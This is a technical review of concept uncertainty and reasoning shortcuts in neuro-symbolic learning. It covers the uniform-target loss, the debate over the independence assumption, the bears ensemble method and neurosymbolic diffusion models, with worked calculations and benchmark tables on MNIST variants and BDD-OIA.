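Each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to the probability the answer already has. Suppose the model starts with probability 0.3 on (0,1), 0.1 on (1,0) and the rest on wrong answers, so that P = 0.4. With a step size of 1, the score of (0,1) rises by 0.45 and that of (1,0) by 0.15. This makes (0,1) about 4 times as likely as (1,0), up from 3 times. The initial difference came from the random starting weights, and each step widens it.

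Zombori and colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect. They prove it for a network with a single layer before the softmax. In one small test with three acceptable answers among 100 outputs, the acceptable answer that started with the highest probability ended up with all the probability.

The pull weakens as P approaches 1, so a model may not collapse completely. When van Krieken and colleagues trained small expressive models for 10,000 steps in 2024, the models ended at many different mixtures of the allowed combinations, but most were close to a single combination. An expressive model can therefore fail to learn the right uncertainty even though it can represent it.

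### A loss that aims for the even split

To counter this, van Krieken and colleagues trained the joint model with a different loss, which we can call the uniform-target loss. It compares the model's distribution with an even split over the label-consistent set, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If m combinations yield the correct label, the loss is

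−(1/m) Σ ln(m × p(c | input)), summed over those m combinations.

It is zero only if each of them has probability 1/m. On XOR, where m is 2, the loss is 0 for an even split, 0.51 for a split of 0.9 to 0.1, and 1.61 for a split of 0.99 to 0.01. The ordinary loss is 0 in all three cases. Trained this way, the joint model predicted 99.7% of the labels correctly and, when the digits differed, gave each of the two valid pairs a probability of about one half.

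The same loss fails to train a factorised model on this task. If the label is 1, the valid pairs are (0,1) and (1,0), with probabilities (1 − a)b and a(1 − b). If the label is 0, they are (0,0) and (1,1), with probabilities (1 − a)(1 − b) and ab. The loss depends only on the product of the two probabilities, which is ab(1 − a)(1 − b) in both cases. So the loss is the same whatever the label, and it is lowest when a and b are both 1/2. The network learns to output 1/2 for every image. In the experiment it got 51% of the labels right.

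Rewarding entropy has the same problem. In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues tested this by adding an entropy term to the ordinary loss in a task where two lights must not both be on. With enough weight on this term, expressive models moved close to an even split over the three allowed combinations. Training factorised models led to a compromise that gave the forbidden combination a probability of 0.023.

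A weakness of the uniform target is that it uses the label-consistent set instead of the confusion set. The two sets are identical for XOR with a shared network, but they differ on MNIST-Half, where the loss would push a model to be uncertain about the digits in 0 + 1 even though the data identify them.

### The dispute over independence

Researchers disagree about how much harm the independence assumption does. In a 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues argue that it makes models overconfident and hard to train.

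The first criticism rests on the example of two lights, one red and one green, that must not both be on. A factorised model satisfies this rule with probability 1 − p(red) × p(green), which reaches 1 only if the model is certain that a particular light is off, even when the data don't determine which. Giving each light a probability of 1/2 and then discarding the forbidden combination would leave a probability of 1/3 for each of the other three. But training will move the model away from this solution, because before the combination is discarded the model satisfies the rule with a probability of only 3/4, which gives a loss of 0.29.

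The second charge is that the loss separates a factorised model's perfect solutions. On XOR, the model has exactly two for a pair of different digits, (0,1) and (1,0). Moving between them in small steps means passing through a point where both digits have the same probability of being 1 (a = b). There the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 0.69. A model that starts to learn the swap is therefore likely to stay with it. The same analysis shows that the perfect solutions for adding two digits are also isolated points. However, the analysis covers the concept probabilities for only one input at a time, and a network's weights may offer other routes between solutions.

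Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, objected that the 2024 analysis used only examples that obey the rule. They built a version of the task, Traffic Lights, in which two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, stand for the lights and the label states whether the rule holds. They included examples that obey the rule and examples that break it. Their factorised model learned to recognise all four combinations with high probability, while a joint model with four outputs collapsed, giving the same answer to all three permitted combinations. When they removed the examples that break the rule, the factorised model failed too and answered "both off" to everything. They concluded that leaving out these examples causes the overconfidence and that independence helps.

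In their reply later that year, van Krieken and colleagues pointed out that Traffic Lights has no shortcuts for a factorised model. Only two 1s break the rule, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like from the examples that break it. If a pair contains a 1 and obeys the rule, the other digit must be a 0. A test that Marconato and colleagues describe in their overview of the field confirms that there are no shortcuts for a network that reads every image in the same way. The test puts the same value in every position and checks whether different values give different labels. Traffic Lights passes because (0,0) obeys the rule and (1,1) breaks it. If the data contain both pairs, a network that misreads either digit gets a label wrong. In XOR, (0,0) and (1,1) have the same label, so a network that reads 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s still labels both pairs correctly.

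The joint model faces a harder problem on the same data because it can assign any of the three permitted pairs to each of the three permitted inputs. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 compatible maps, only one of which is correct. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires therefore compared a model that has no shortcuts on this task with one that has 26.

Van Krieken and colleagues then tested both tasks side by side. They added an autoregressive model, which predicts the first digit and then predicts the second one given the first. All the combinations below got at least 99.7% of the labels right:

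| Model | Loss | Traffic Lights: concept accuracy | Traffic Lights: concept ECE | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | ordinary | 99.9% | 0.00 | 45% | 0.55 |
| Joint | ordinary | 69% | 0.30 | 54% | 0.45 |
| Joint | uniform-target | 76% | 0.01 | 46% | 0.07 |
| Autoregressive | ordinary | 99.9% | 0.00 | 45% | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive | uniform-target | 89% | 0.15 | 51% | 0.10 |

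On XOR, no method can be expected to read more than about half the digits correctly on average, so the relevant column is calibration error. It is low only for the two models with the uniform-target loss.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires are right that a factorised model can be the better choice when the task has no shortcuts for it, and that an expressive model isn't automatically an improvement. But their experiment can't show that a factorised model copes with shortcuts, because it had none. Missing negative examples don't explain the XOR result, since that task includes both labels and the factorised model still learned the swap in 11 of 20 runs.

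Van Krieken and colleagues have proved that a factorised model can't be aware of most shortcuts. Their earlier suggestion that independence makes models overconfident is less secure, because the joint and autoregressive models were also badly overconfident on XOR under the ordinary loss. No model in the table did well on both tasks with the same loss. The autoregressive model needed the ordinary loss to solve Traffic Lights fully and the uniform-target loss to be aware on XOR. It also needed a special design that limited the information it received about the first digit when predicting the second. Simpler designs collapsed on Traffic Lights, as the joint model had. Developers still have to find out whether their task has shortcuts before they choose a loss.

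The dispute is also about what the programming languages can express. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires argue that independence doesn't limit what DeepProbLog can express, because its programs can build any distribution out of independent random choices. For XOR, one could add a hidden coin flip to the program and let the rules swap both digits on tails. With a fair coin, the concepts come out as (0,1) half the time and (1,0) the other half, and the label is always right.

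Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but reply that it requires changing the program and adding a latent variable. Researchers who compare models on standard benchmarks normally use the programs as given. The coin also has to be fair, and the ordinary loss won't make it fair, since the label is right whatever the coin's bias. A developer would have to know about the swap in advance and fix the probability by hand.

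Marra and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They call independence a modelling choice, and hold that the results about shortcuts apply only to models that make this choice, not to all of neuro-symbolic AI. That seems right, but the alternatives have drawbacks. A joint output layer needs one output per combination of concepts, which is practical for four combinations but not for two million. An autoregressive model needs far fewer outputs, but *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) notes that it makes the sum over concept combinations hard to compute. Averaging several factorised models avoids this difficulty, because the label probability of the average is the average of the models' label probabilities.

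## Training an ensemble whose members disagree about concepts: the bears method

The bears method averages factorised models that agree on labels but disagree on concepts. Marconato and colleagues train the models in sequence and reward each new model for predicting different concepts from the earlier ones.

### The procedure

Bears has four steps:

1. Train one member in the usual way, so that it gives the correct labels a high probability.
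2. Keep that member fixed and start a new network from a different random seed. Train it on the same data to predict the labels, with an added reward for concept predictions that differ from those of the existing members.
3. Repeat step 2 until the ensemble has the planned number of members.
4. Average the members' concept distributions, giving each member the same weight.

When training member number t, the quantity to maximise for each example is

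ln p_t(label | input) + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ p̄_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t).

Here p_t is the distribution of the new member, member t, over concept combinations for that input, and p̄_t is the average distribution of members 1 to t. The KL divergence measures how far p_t is from this average. H(p_t) is the entropy of p_t, and the developer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂. For member 1, the average is the member's own distribution, so the KL term is zero.

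Step 4 has to average the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts, since averaging each digit's probabilities separately would often produce digits that add up to the wrong sum. *Moose* (2026), which applies bears to a system for learning concepts under rules written in a description logic, averages each concept's probability separately. This is fine for reporting how confident the ensemble is about one concept, but it discards the dependencies between concepts that keep the label correct.

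In bears, every member is trained on the full training set, whereas bagging, another common way to build an ensemble, trains each member on a random resample of the data. Resampling would make little difference on MNIST-Half, because its 2,940 training examples contain only four kinds of pair. Practically every resample would include all four kinds and leave the same three maps compatible with the data. If a resample did lack one of the sums, the member trained on it could learn a map that the full data rule out. The differences between members in bears come from the random seeds and the reward for disagreement.

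### How much disagreement can earn

The KL term has a ceiling, because the new member is part of the average it is compared with. Written out, the term is

KL(p_t ‖ p̄_t) = Σ p_t(c) ln [p_t(c) / p̄_t(c)], summed over the concept combinations c.

The new member has weight 1/t in the average, so p̄_t(c) is at least p_t(c)/t. The fraction in the brackets therefore can't exceed t, and the KL term can't exceed ln t. The KL term reaches ln t when the earlier members give zero probability to the combinations that the new member predicts.

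If two members are both certain but disagree, their average gives the new member's answer a probability of 1/2, so the KL term is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If they agree, the average gives that answer a probability of 1, so the term is ln 1 = 0.

MNIST-Half shows how this steers a whole ensemble. Suppose that member 1 learns Shortcut A and that every later member is certain of its answers. The table gives the KL term for each map that the next member could learn, on an image pair that contains a 2:

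| New member | Maps already taken | Identity | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A, B | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | A, B, identity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | A, B, identity, A | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The reward is always highest for the map that the fewest members have learned, so five members would split two, two and one across the three maps. The entropy for a 2 is then 1.05, close to the target of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. On the pairs 0 + 0 and 0 + 1, all three maps give the same reading, so the term is zero whichever map a member learns. The reward therefore favours disagreement about open concepts but not about identifiable ones, as long as the members still predict the labels correctly.

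### Two details to check in an implementation

The pseudocode in the 2024 preprint conflicts with the objective. It adds γ₁ times the KL term and γ₂ times the entropy to a loss that the training loop minimises. Implemented as written, this would reward members for agreeing with each other and for being certain. A formula elsewhere in the same appendix gives both terms the correct sign, although it prints the label probability where a loss needs its negative logarithm. The poster by Marconato and colleagues for the 2024 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) repeats the objective from the main text. The reported ensembles disagree far more than ordinary ones, so the experiments presumably used the intended signs. A developer can check a new implementation by tracking the KL term during training. If it shrinks towards zero on every kind of input, the sign may be wrong.

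Descriptions of the method also define the running average differently. In their conference slides, Marconato and colleagues compare the new member with an average of the earlier members only, which removes the ceiling of ln t. If the earlier members give a combination a probability of one in a million, a new member that predicts it with certainty gets a reward of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. The earlier members may give that combination a low probability because it leads to the wrong label, so this version can reward a new member for making mistakes. Including the new member in the average is safer.

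### Where the ensemble's uncertainty comes from

The objective may look like a collection of useful penalties, but its two added terms come from splitting the entropy of an ensemble into two parts. Let the members have weights λ₁, …, λ_K that add up to 1, and let p̄ be their weighted average. By definition, the entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) ln p̄(c) = −Σᵢ λᵢ Σ pᵢ(c) ln p̄(c).

Inside the last sum, ln p̄(c) can be replaced with ln pᵢ(c) − ln [pᵢ(c)/p̄(c)], which is the same number. Separating the two pieces gives

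H(p̄) = Σᵢ λᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) + Σᵢ λᵢ H(pᵢ).

The KL sum is the disagreement between members, and the remaining sum is their average individual uncertainty. Raising either one raises the entropy of the ensemble.

Disagreement between members and uncertainty within each member are interchangeable for a single digit, because either can produce the same average prediction. If three members read a 2 as "2", "3" and "4" respectively, each with certainty, their disagreement is ln 3 and their individual uncertainty is zero. If three identical members all assign a probability of 1/3 to each of these readings, their disagreement is zero and their individual uncertainty is ln 3.

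Bears normally uses factorised members, which can't be uncertain about both digits in a pair and still be certain of their sum. On tasks like this, the uncertainty therefore has to come from disagreement between members. The KL term helps because it is a convex function of the new member's probabilities, so it is highest when the member puts all its probability on a single combination of digits. Marconato and colleagues found that the entropy term made almost no difference on the two digit tasks and set γ₂ to zero there.

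### How many members it takes

Marconato and colleagues prove that, under the two assumptions about images and labels from the first section, an ensemble of accurate, certain members can reach the target entropy with no more members than there are compatible maps. That limit would be too high to help with BDD-OIA, where the number of shortcuts is hundreds of digits long. But an ensemble often needs far fewer members, because together they only have to cover the readings of each concept.

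In the driving example, two members are enough for four compatible maps. For the 36 maps of MNIST-Even-Odd, six are enough if no two share a reading of the even digits or of the odd digits.

An ensemble can also have too few members. If each of its t members is certain, the ensemble can give a digit at most t different readings, so its entropy is at most ln t. Marconato and colleagues used five members for MNIST-Half, MNIST-Even-Odd and Kandinsky, and 20 for BDD-OIA. On MNIST-Even-Odd, five certain members can reach at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61 per digit, slightly below the target of ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

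Twenty members can represent only a tiny fraction of the shortcuts in BDD-OIA. But its concepts are yes-or-no properties, so two members that disagree about a concept are enough to show that it is open. The ensemble therefore needs at least one such disagreement for every open concept. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable set of members exists, not that training members one after another will find it. It also assumes that the members predict the labels perfectly, and those trained on BDD-OIA are far from doing so.

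### Choosing the weights

Marconato and colleagues scaled both added terms to between 0 and 1 by dividing the KL term by its maximum, ln t, and the entropy by its maximum, k ln 2 for k yes-or-no concepts. They then tried seven values between 0.1 and 10 for each weight and chose those that combined low label loss with high diversity among the members. Developers can compute label loss and diversity without concept labels, but the two goals conflict, so they have to decide how much label accuracy to give up for more diversity.

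The best value of γ₁, the reward's weight, varied widely between systems. On the digit tasks, Marconato and colleagues used 0.8 for DeepProbLog, 5 for Semantic Loss and 0.1 for Logic Tensor Networks. Semantic Loss penalises concept predictions that break the rules, while Logic Tensor Networks replaces true and false with degrees of truth and trains the network to satisfy the rules as far as possible. The three systems have different label losses, and the strength of the reward matters only relative to that loss, so a weight that works for one system is a poor guide to another.

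If the weights are too low, the members tend to converge on the same shortcut. One likely reason is that the KL term is smallest, and almost flat, where the new member agrees with the old ones, so it hardly pushes away a member that has already settled on their shortcut. Moving to a different shortcut would also take the member through readings that give wrong sums. The term therefore has to act early in training, before the member settles, and it may not do so if its weight is low.

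If the weights are too high, the members differ but predict labels poorly. A short calculation for DeepProbLog shows where this begins. Suppose the earlier members all read an identifiable digit correctly and any other reading would give a wrong label. If the new member moves a small probability ε to a wrong reading, its label term falls by about ε. Its scaled KL term rises by about

ε × (ln t − 1 + 1/t) / ln t.

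For the fifth member this is about ε/2, so when γ₁ is above 2, the member gains more from disagreeing than it loses on the label. If γ₁ is 5, it would do best by giving the wrong reading a probability of about 0.87. For the twentieth member, the threshold falls to about 1.5. Marconato and colleagues chose 0.8 for DeepProbLog, which is below all of these thresholds. The calculation doesn't apply to their value of 5 for Semantic Loss, which computes its label loss differently.

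BDD-OIA and Kandinsky needed other settings because the KL term alone didn't produce a useful range of shortcuts on them. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues set γ₁ to 0.1 and γ₂ to 1. With both terms on the same scale, this gives the members' individual uncertainty ten times as much weight as their disagreement, so bears relies less on disagreement for this task than its description suggests.

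### Why standard uncertainty methods miss the alternatives

Marconato and colleagues compared bears with four existing methods for making a neural network less overconfident. Most of these methods approximate Bayesian inference, which averages the predictions of all possible settings of a network's weights, giving more influence to settings that explain the data better. When a task has shortcuts, the settings that explain the labels well form many separate groups, at least one for each compatible map. A good approximation has to include several of these groups.

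Monte Carlo (MC) dropout makes several predictions with one trained network, switching off random neurons each time, and averages the results. Because all these variants come from the same trained network, they normally follow the same shortcut. If the network labels every 2 as a "3", switching off a few neurons may slightly lower the probability of "3", but there is no reason for that probability to shift to "4".

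The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It puts a normal distribution around the trained weights, wider in directions where changing them has little effect on the label loss, and averages over samples from that distribution. These samples again stay near one solution. The method lowers the network's confidence, but sometimes on concepts the network should be confident about. On MNIST-Half, especially when combined with Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks, it often failed to keep uncertainty low for the digit 0, which can be identified from the data.

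A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random seeds, so it can reach other shortcuts, but whether it does is largely luck. In the XOR experiment, about half of the separately trained models learned the swap, so averaging them would have given almost the right uncertainty. On other tasks, most seeds may lead to the same shortcut. Pushing the members' weights apart doesn't solve this problem, since very different weights can compute the same concepts. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any predictions. Bears instead measures the distance between members by the concepts they predict.

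The remaining competitor, the probabilistic concept-bottleneck model (PCBM), changes the extractor to output a normal distribution for each concept instead of a single score. PCBM can express uncertainty, but its training does not direct that uncertainty towards concepts with several compatible meanings.

### Results on the digit tasks

Marconato and colleagues applied each method to DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows the concept ECE on MNIST-Half for the kinds of pair that occur in training, where lower is better:

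| Method | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| PCBM | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Bears | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Bears roughly halves the error for all three systems. The deep ensemble is the most informative comparison because it has the same number of members and lacks only the reward for disagreeing about concepts. With DeepProbLog, the deep ensemble reduces the error by 0.05, while bears reduces it by 0.32.

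The gap is wider on new combinations of the same digits, such as 1 + 3. Here bears lowered the concept ECE from 0.87 to 0.38 for DeepProbLog, from 0.88 to 0.37 for Semantic Loss, and from 0.87 to 0.32 for Logic Tensor Networks. The deep ensemble with DeepProbLog had a concept ECE of 0.77. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for bears. This larger spread may be because only some ordinary ensembles happen to contain several shortcuts.

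Bears didn't improve digit accuracy, which was about 43% on familiar pairs and 39% on new ones with or without it. DeepProbLog still got only 6% of the new sums right, but its label ECE on them fell from 0.92 to 0.39. Its accuracy barely changed but its confidence fell a lot, as it should in an aware model when the concepts fail on a new task. Label ECE fell less for Semantic Loss, from 0.95 to 0.75. In these experiments, Semantic Loss used a separate small network to compute the sum from the extractor's outputs, and that network's predictions may have remained confident even when the concepts were uncertain.

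DeepProbLog's concept calibration improved, but its label calibration got worse, with label ECE on familiar pairs rising from 0.02 to 0.09. Its label accuracy was 99%, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.01 of that error. The ensemble must have been underconfident, giving the right sum a probability of about 0.9 when its predictions were almost always right. For Logic Tensor Networks, the label ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.06, while for Semantic Loss it stayed at 0.01. Underconfidence could arise when a member isn't quite certain of a valid pair of digits, because it then gives some probability to pairs with the wrong sum.

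A model that is certain of every digit and reads 43% of them correctly should have an ECE of 0.57, but the plain systems have values around 0.70. Marconato and colleagues presumably computed accuracy and calibration on different bases. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between methods, but it makes it hard to tell how far an ECE of 0.37 is from the best an ensemble could achieve.

MNIST-Even-Odd, where shortcuts affect all ten digits, gives a similar picture:

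| System | Concept ECE: plain | Concept ECE: deep ensemble | Concept ECE: bears | Label accuracy: plain | Label accuracy: bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 71% | 93% |
| Semantic Loss | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 97% | 99% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 70% | 89% |

The comparison is clearest for Semantic Loss, which predicted the labels well both with and without bears. The other two systems struggled to learn the sums without bears and learned them much better with it, so part of their improvement in calibration may have come from better training in general. With bears, DeepProbLog's label ECE again rose, from 0.11 to 0.21, while that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

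The Semantic Loss result also indicates that the reward produced a lot of disagreement among the members, but not the maximum. Their averaged prediction was correct for only 1% of the digits, so its ECE of 0.34 implies an average confidence of about 0.35. If the five members had each been certain of a different reading, that confidence would have been 0.2. Typically, then, nearly two of the five must have agreed on a digit's most popular reading, or several must have given it partial confidence that added up to the same amount.

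### Results on driving scenes

On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog, the one system of the three that guarantees that its predictions obey the safety rules. Both the deep ensemble and bears had 20 members:

| Method | Mean concept ECE | Concept F1 | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.84 | 34% | 72% |
| MC dropout | 0.83 | 34% | 72% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 34% | 67% |
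| PCBM | 0.68 | 42% | 68% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.79 | 35% | 72% |
| Bears | 0.58 | 42% | 70% |

Bears had the lowest concept calibration error and lost two points of F1 on the actions. Its label calibration error fell slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06, so the worsening seen with DeepProbLog on digits didn't recur. But a concept calibration error of 0.58 is still large, and a user who trusted the ensemble's confidence in a single concept would often be badly misled.

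The paper also reports much better values for groups of concepts. The error fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for concepts related to going forward or stopping, from 0.79 to 0.10 for those related to turning right, and from 0.59 to 0.02 for those related to turning left. Each of the 21 concepts belongs to one of these groups, so the overall mean couldn't be as high as 0.58 if the group values were simple averages over their concepts. The group values probably come from pooling all predictions in a group before comparing confidence with accuracy. Pooling lets overconfidence in one concept cancel underconfidence in another, so the overall mean is the better guide to how far one can trust a single concept.

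It is also unclear how much of the improvement on BDD-OIA comes from disagreement. The entropy term had ten times the weight of the KL term, and a single factorised model can often raise its entropy without making its label predictions worse, for instance by being unsure about pedestrians when it is certain of a red light. This uncertainty arises because the label doesn't depend on those concepts in that image, even though the rest of the training data may identify them. A single DeepProbLog model trained with the entropy term alone would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

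### Training cost

Training time grows at least in proportion to the number of members, and the members can't be trained in parallel because each one needs the finished earlier members. A later member is also slower to train than an ordinary model, because every step compares its predictions with those of all earlier members. On MNIST-Half with DeepProbLog, a training step for the last of five members took 6.6 times as long as one for the plain model and 4.3 times as long as one for a member of the deep ensemble. For the other two systems, bears took between two and three times as long as the deep ensemble.

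Developers could probably avoid much of this overhead. The earlier members no longer change, so a program can compute their predictions for each training image once and store them. For factorised members, it only has to store one set of probabilities per concept.

The KL term is harder to simplify because an average of factorised models isn't factorised, so the term doesn't split into one small sum per concept. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, the exact sum has about two million terms per image, so a large task will need an approximation.

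An ensemble has to run all its members to make a prediction, and *Moose* reports that the computation required is proportional to their number. With five small networks, the measured times were close to those of MC dropout and the Laplace approximation, which Marconato and colleagues ran with 30 samples each. The extra computation is easiest to justify when developers plan to reuse the concepts or verify properties that depend on them. An experiment on Kandinsky showed that the ensemble's uncertainty can also help decide which concepts people should label.

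### Tests since 2024

Later work has mostly used bears as a baseline or a component. In 2025, Emile van Krieken and colleagues reported that their diffusion model had better concept calibration than bears on the digit tasks. Van Krieken also co-authored the bears paper, so this isn't an outside test of the method.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) gives evidence of how stable the results are. It uses a variant of bears that averages over the previous members only and omits the normalising constants, and it measures the ECE of identifiable and confusable digits separately. With a strong reward for diversity, the ECE on the confusable digits ranged from 0.097 to 0.314 across four repetitions. The same settings can thus produce a well-calibrated ensemble or one with about three times the error, so a single run is not enough to predict the result of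 another. The variant's KL term has no upper bound, which may have contributed to this spread, so the original objective could be more stable. In the 2024 results, the concept ECE of DeepProbLog with bears had a standard deviation of 0.01 on MNIST-Half and 0.07 on MNIST-Even-Odd.

Adding members doesn't guarantee stability either. On another task in the same 2026 paper, a 20-member ensemble built without regard to which meanings its members had learned had an ECE of 0.532. When the members were balanced across the possible meanings with the help of concept labels, the ECE was 0.084. Developers who use bears for its intended purpose don't have those labels. They can still train the whole ensemble several times and check whether the same concepts are uncertain each time, although this multiplies the training time again.

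## Getting the uncertainty from a single model

Bears needs several networks because a factorised network can't represent uncertainty about concepts that depend on each other and still get the labels right. Two other methods need only one network. A neurosymbolic diffusion model predicts the concepts in several steps, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. Symmetry averaging takes a trained model and averages its probabilities over concepts that are interchangeable under the rules.

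### Predicting concepts step by step

Diffusion models are best known as image generators that learn to remove noise from a picture little by little. Van Krieken and colleagues applied the idea to neuro-symbolic predictors in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. Their noise is masking, which replaces a concept's value with a blank, and the network learns to fill in the blanks.

To make a prediction, the model starts with every concept blank. The network takes the image and the values filled in so far, and outputs a probability distribution for each blank. A sampler then picks one blank at random, draws a value from its distribution and keeps that value. The network runs again with the new value as an extra input, and the process repeats until no blanks are left.

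In the XOR task, the label indicates whether two handwritten digits differ. If the images show a 0 and a 1 and both concepts are still blank, an aware model gives each digit a 1/2 probability of being 1. If the sampler draws "1" for the first digit, the network reads the second as "0" with certainty. Half of the runs end in (1,0) and half in (0,1), and every run gives the right label. The same mechanism can handle three readings on MNIST-Half, where a model that has read a 2 as "4" must read the 3 beside it as "1".

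The predictions within a single step are still independent. If the sampler filled in both XOR digits at once, each with probability 1/2, it would get the label wrong half the time. Filling in one concept per step avoids this but takes as many steps as there are concepts. This is manageable for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA. For a task with 900 concepts, van Krieken and colleagues used 20 steps, so the sampler filled in about 45 concepts at a time and lost some of the dependencies between them.

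An autoregressive model also predicts concepts one after another, but its label probability is hard to compute. This is easier for a diffusion model because, within a step, the remaining concepts are independent given the values already filled in. The usual tools for factorised models can therefore compute or estimate how likely the label is.

### The training loss

The training data contain no concept values to mask, so the model has to supply its own. For each training example, the procedure is as follows:

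1. Draw a concept combination from the model's own predictions, keeping only combinations that yield the correct label.
2. Choose a number t between 0 and 1 at random, and mask each concept with probability t.
3. Have the network predict the masked concepts from the image and the unmasked ones.

The loss, averaged over these random choices, has three terms:

(1/t) Σ −ln p(concept | unmasked concepts, input), summed over the masked concepts
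+ Σ −ln p(label part | unmasked concepts, input), summed over the parts of the label
− H(q).

The concept term rewards the network for recovering the values drawn in step 1. The label term rewards concept probabilities that lead to the correct label, treating each part separately when a label has several, such as the digits of a sum. The entropy term rewards the model for drawing many different combinations, since q is the distribution that step 1 draws from. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the label's probability.

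On XOR, this loss is slightly lower for a confident model than for an aware one. A model that is certain of one valid pair has a loss of 0 in all three terms. For an aware model that splits its probability evenly between the two valid pairs, the concept term is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on average, and the entropy term cancels it exactly. The label term is higher, because step 2 masks both digits in a third of cases on average, and the network's independent predictions then give the correct label a probability of only 1/2. This adds ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.23 to the loss.

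The method produces uncertainty because its users reweight the loss terms. On the digit tasks with shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues gave the label term a weight of 1, the entropy term 1.6 and the concept term only 0.0000015. They also divided each term by the number of concepts or label parts. With these weights, the aware XOR model has a loss of 0.23 − 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ −0.32, compared with 0 for the confident model. By the same calculation, an entropy weight below 2/3 would favour the confident model again.

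They report that the weights were critical to performance. Setting the entropy weight low could leave the model poorly calibrated, and setting it high slowed training considerably. In their scaling tests, they used entropy weights of only 0.01 and 0.002. A developer who copied those settings to a task with shortcuts could end up with a diffusion model as overconfident as an ordinary model.

### Approximations in training

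Several parts of this loss take too much computation to calculate exactly on large tasks. In step 1, the program can sample several combinations and keep the one that gets the most label parts right. It can estimate the gradient of the label term by comparing combinations that get a part right with those that don't. This works well when the label has many parts, since a combination can be partly right. With a single stop-or-go label, the estimate contains no information if every sampled combination gives the wrong answer. The method is therefore limited to tasks whose labels split into parts or whose rules compile into a circuit of manageable size.

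The entropy of q is also intractable to compute, because q comes from a sequence of steps. Van Krieken and colleagues replace it with the entropy of the network's prediction when every concept is masked. The *conditional* version considers only combinations of concepts that yield the correct label, which requires a way to list them or a suitable circuit. The *unconditional* version considers all combinations and needs neither.

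Like the uniform-target loss, the conditional version rewards an even split over the label-consistent set, including for pairs such as 0 + 1 in MNIST-Half, where the data determine both digits. The label term counteracts this, because a network that sometimes classifies a 0 as "1" gets 0 + 0 wrong.

### Reading labels and concepts off samples

A diffusion model generates samples of complete concept combinations, not a table of probabilities for all of them. To predict a label, one applies the rules to each sample and takes the most frequent label. The share of samples that contain a concept estimates its probability. On the shortcut benchmarks, van Krieken and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per input, so an estimated probability near 1/2 has a standard error of about 0.016.

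Taking the most frequent reading of each digit separately and then adding the digits instead reduced the conditional version's label accuracy on familiar MNIST-Half pairs from 99% to 60%, since the most frequent readings of two digits may not belong together. On new pairs, it raised accuracy from 28% to 33%, because the dependencies that the model learned from four kinds of training pair can be misleading there.

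### Accuracy and calibration on digits

The next table compares diffusion with DeepProbLog and with bears, using the results that van Krieken and colleagues report. Familiar pairs are the kinds that occur in training, and ECE is the error on concepts:

| Method | Half: digits correct | Half: ECE, familiar | Half: ECE, new | Even-Odd: digits correct | Even-Odd: ECE, familiar | Even-Odd: ECE, new |
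|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 43% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.4% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DeepProbLog with bears | 43% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.5% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 79% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.4% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 71% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 20% | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Both diffusion models predicted at least 97% of the familiar labels correctly. With the conditional entropy, diffusion's calibration error on familiar pairs is about an eighth of the error for bears on MNIST-Half and a tenth on MNIST-Even-Odd. With the unconditional entropy, diffusion is no better calibrated than bears on familiar MNIST-Half pairs. Much of the benefit therefore depends on being able to list the combinations that yield each label, and an expressive network alone is not enough for good calibration. The mean and standard deviation for new MNIST-Even-Odd pairs are identical to those for new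 MNIST-Half pairs, which suggests a copying error, so the Even-Odd result needs to be checked.

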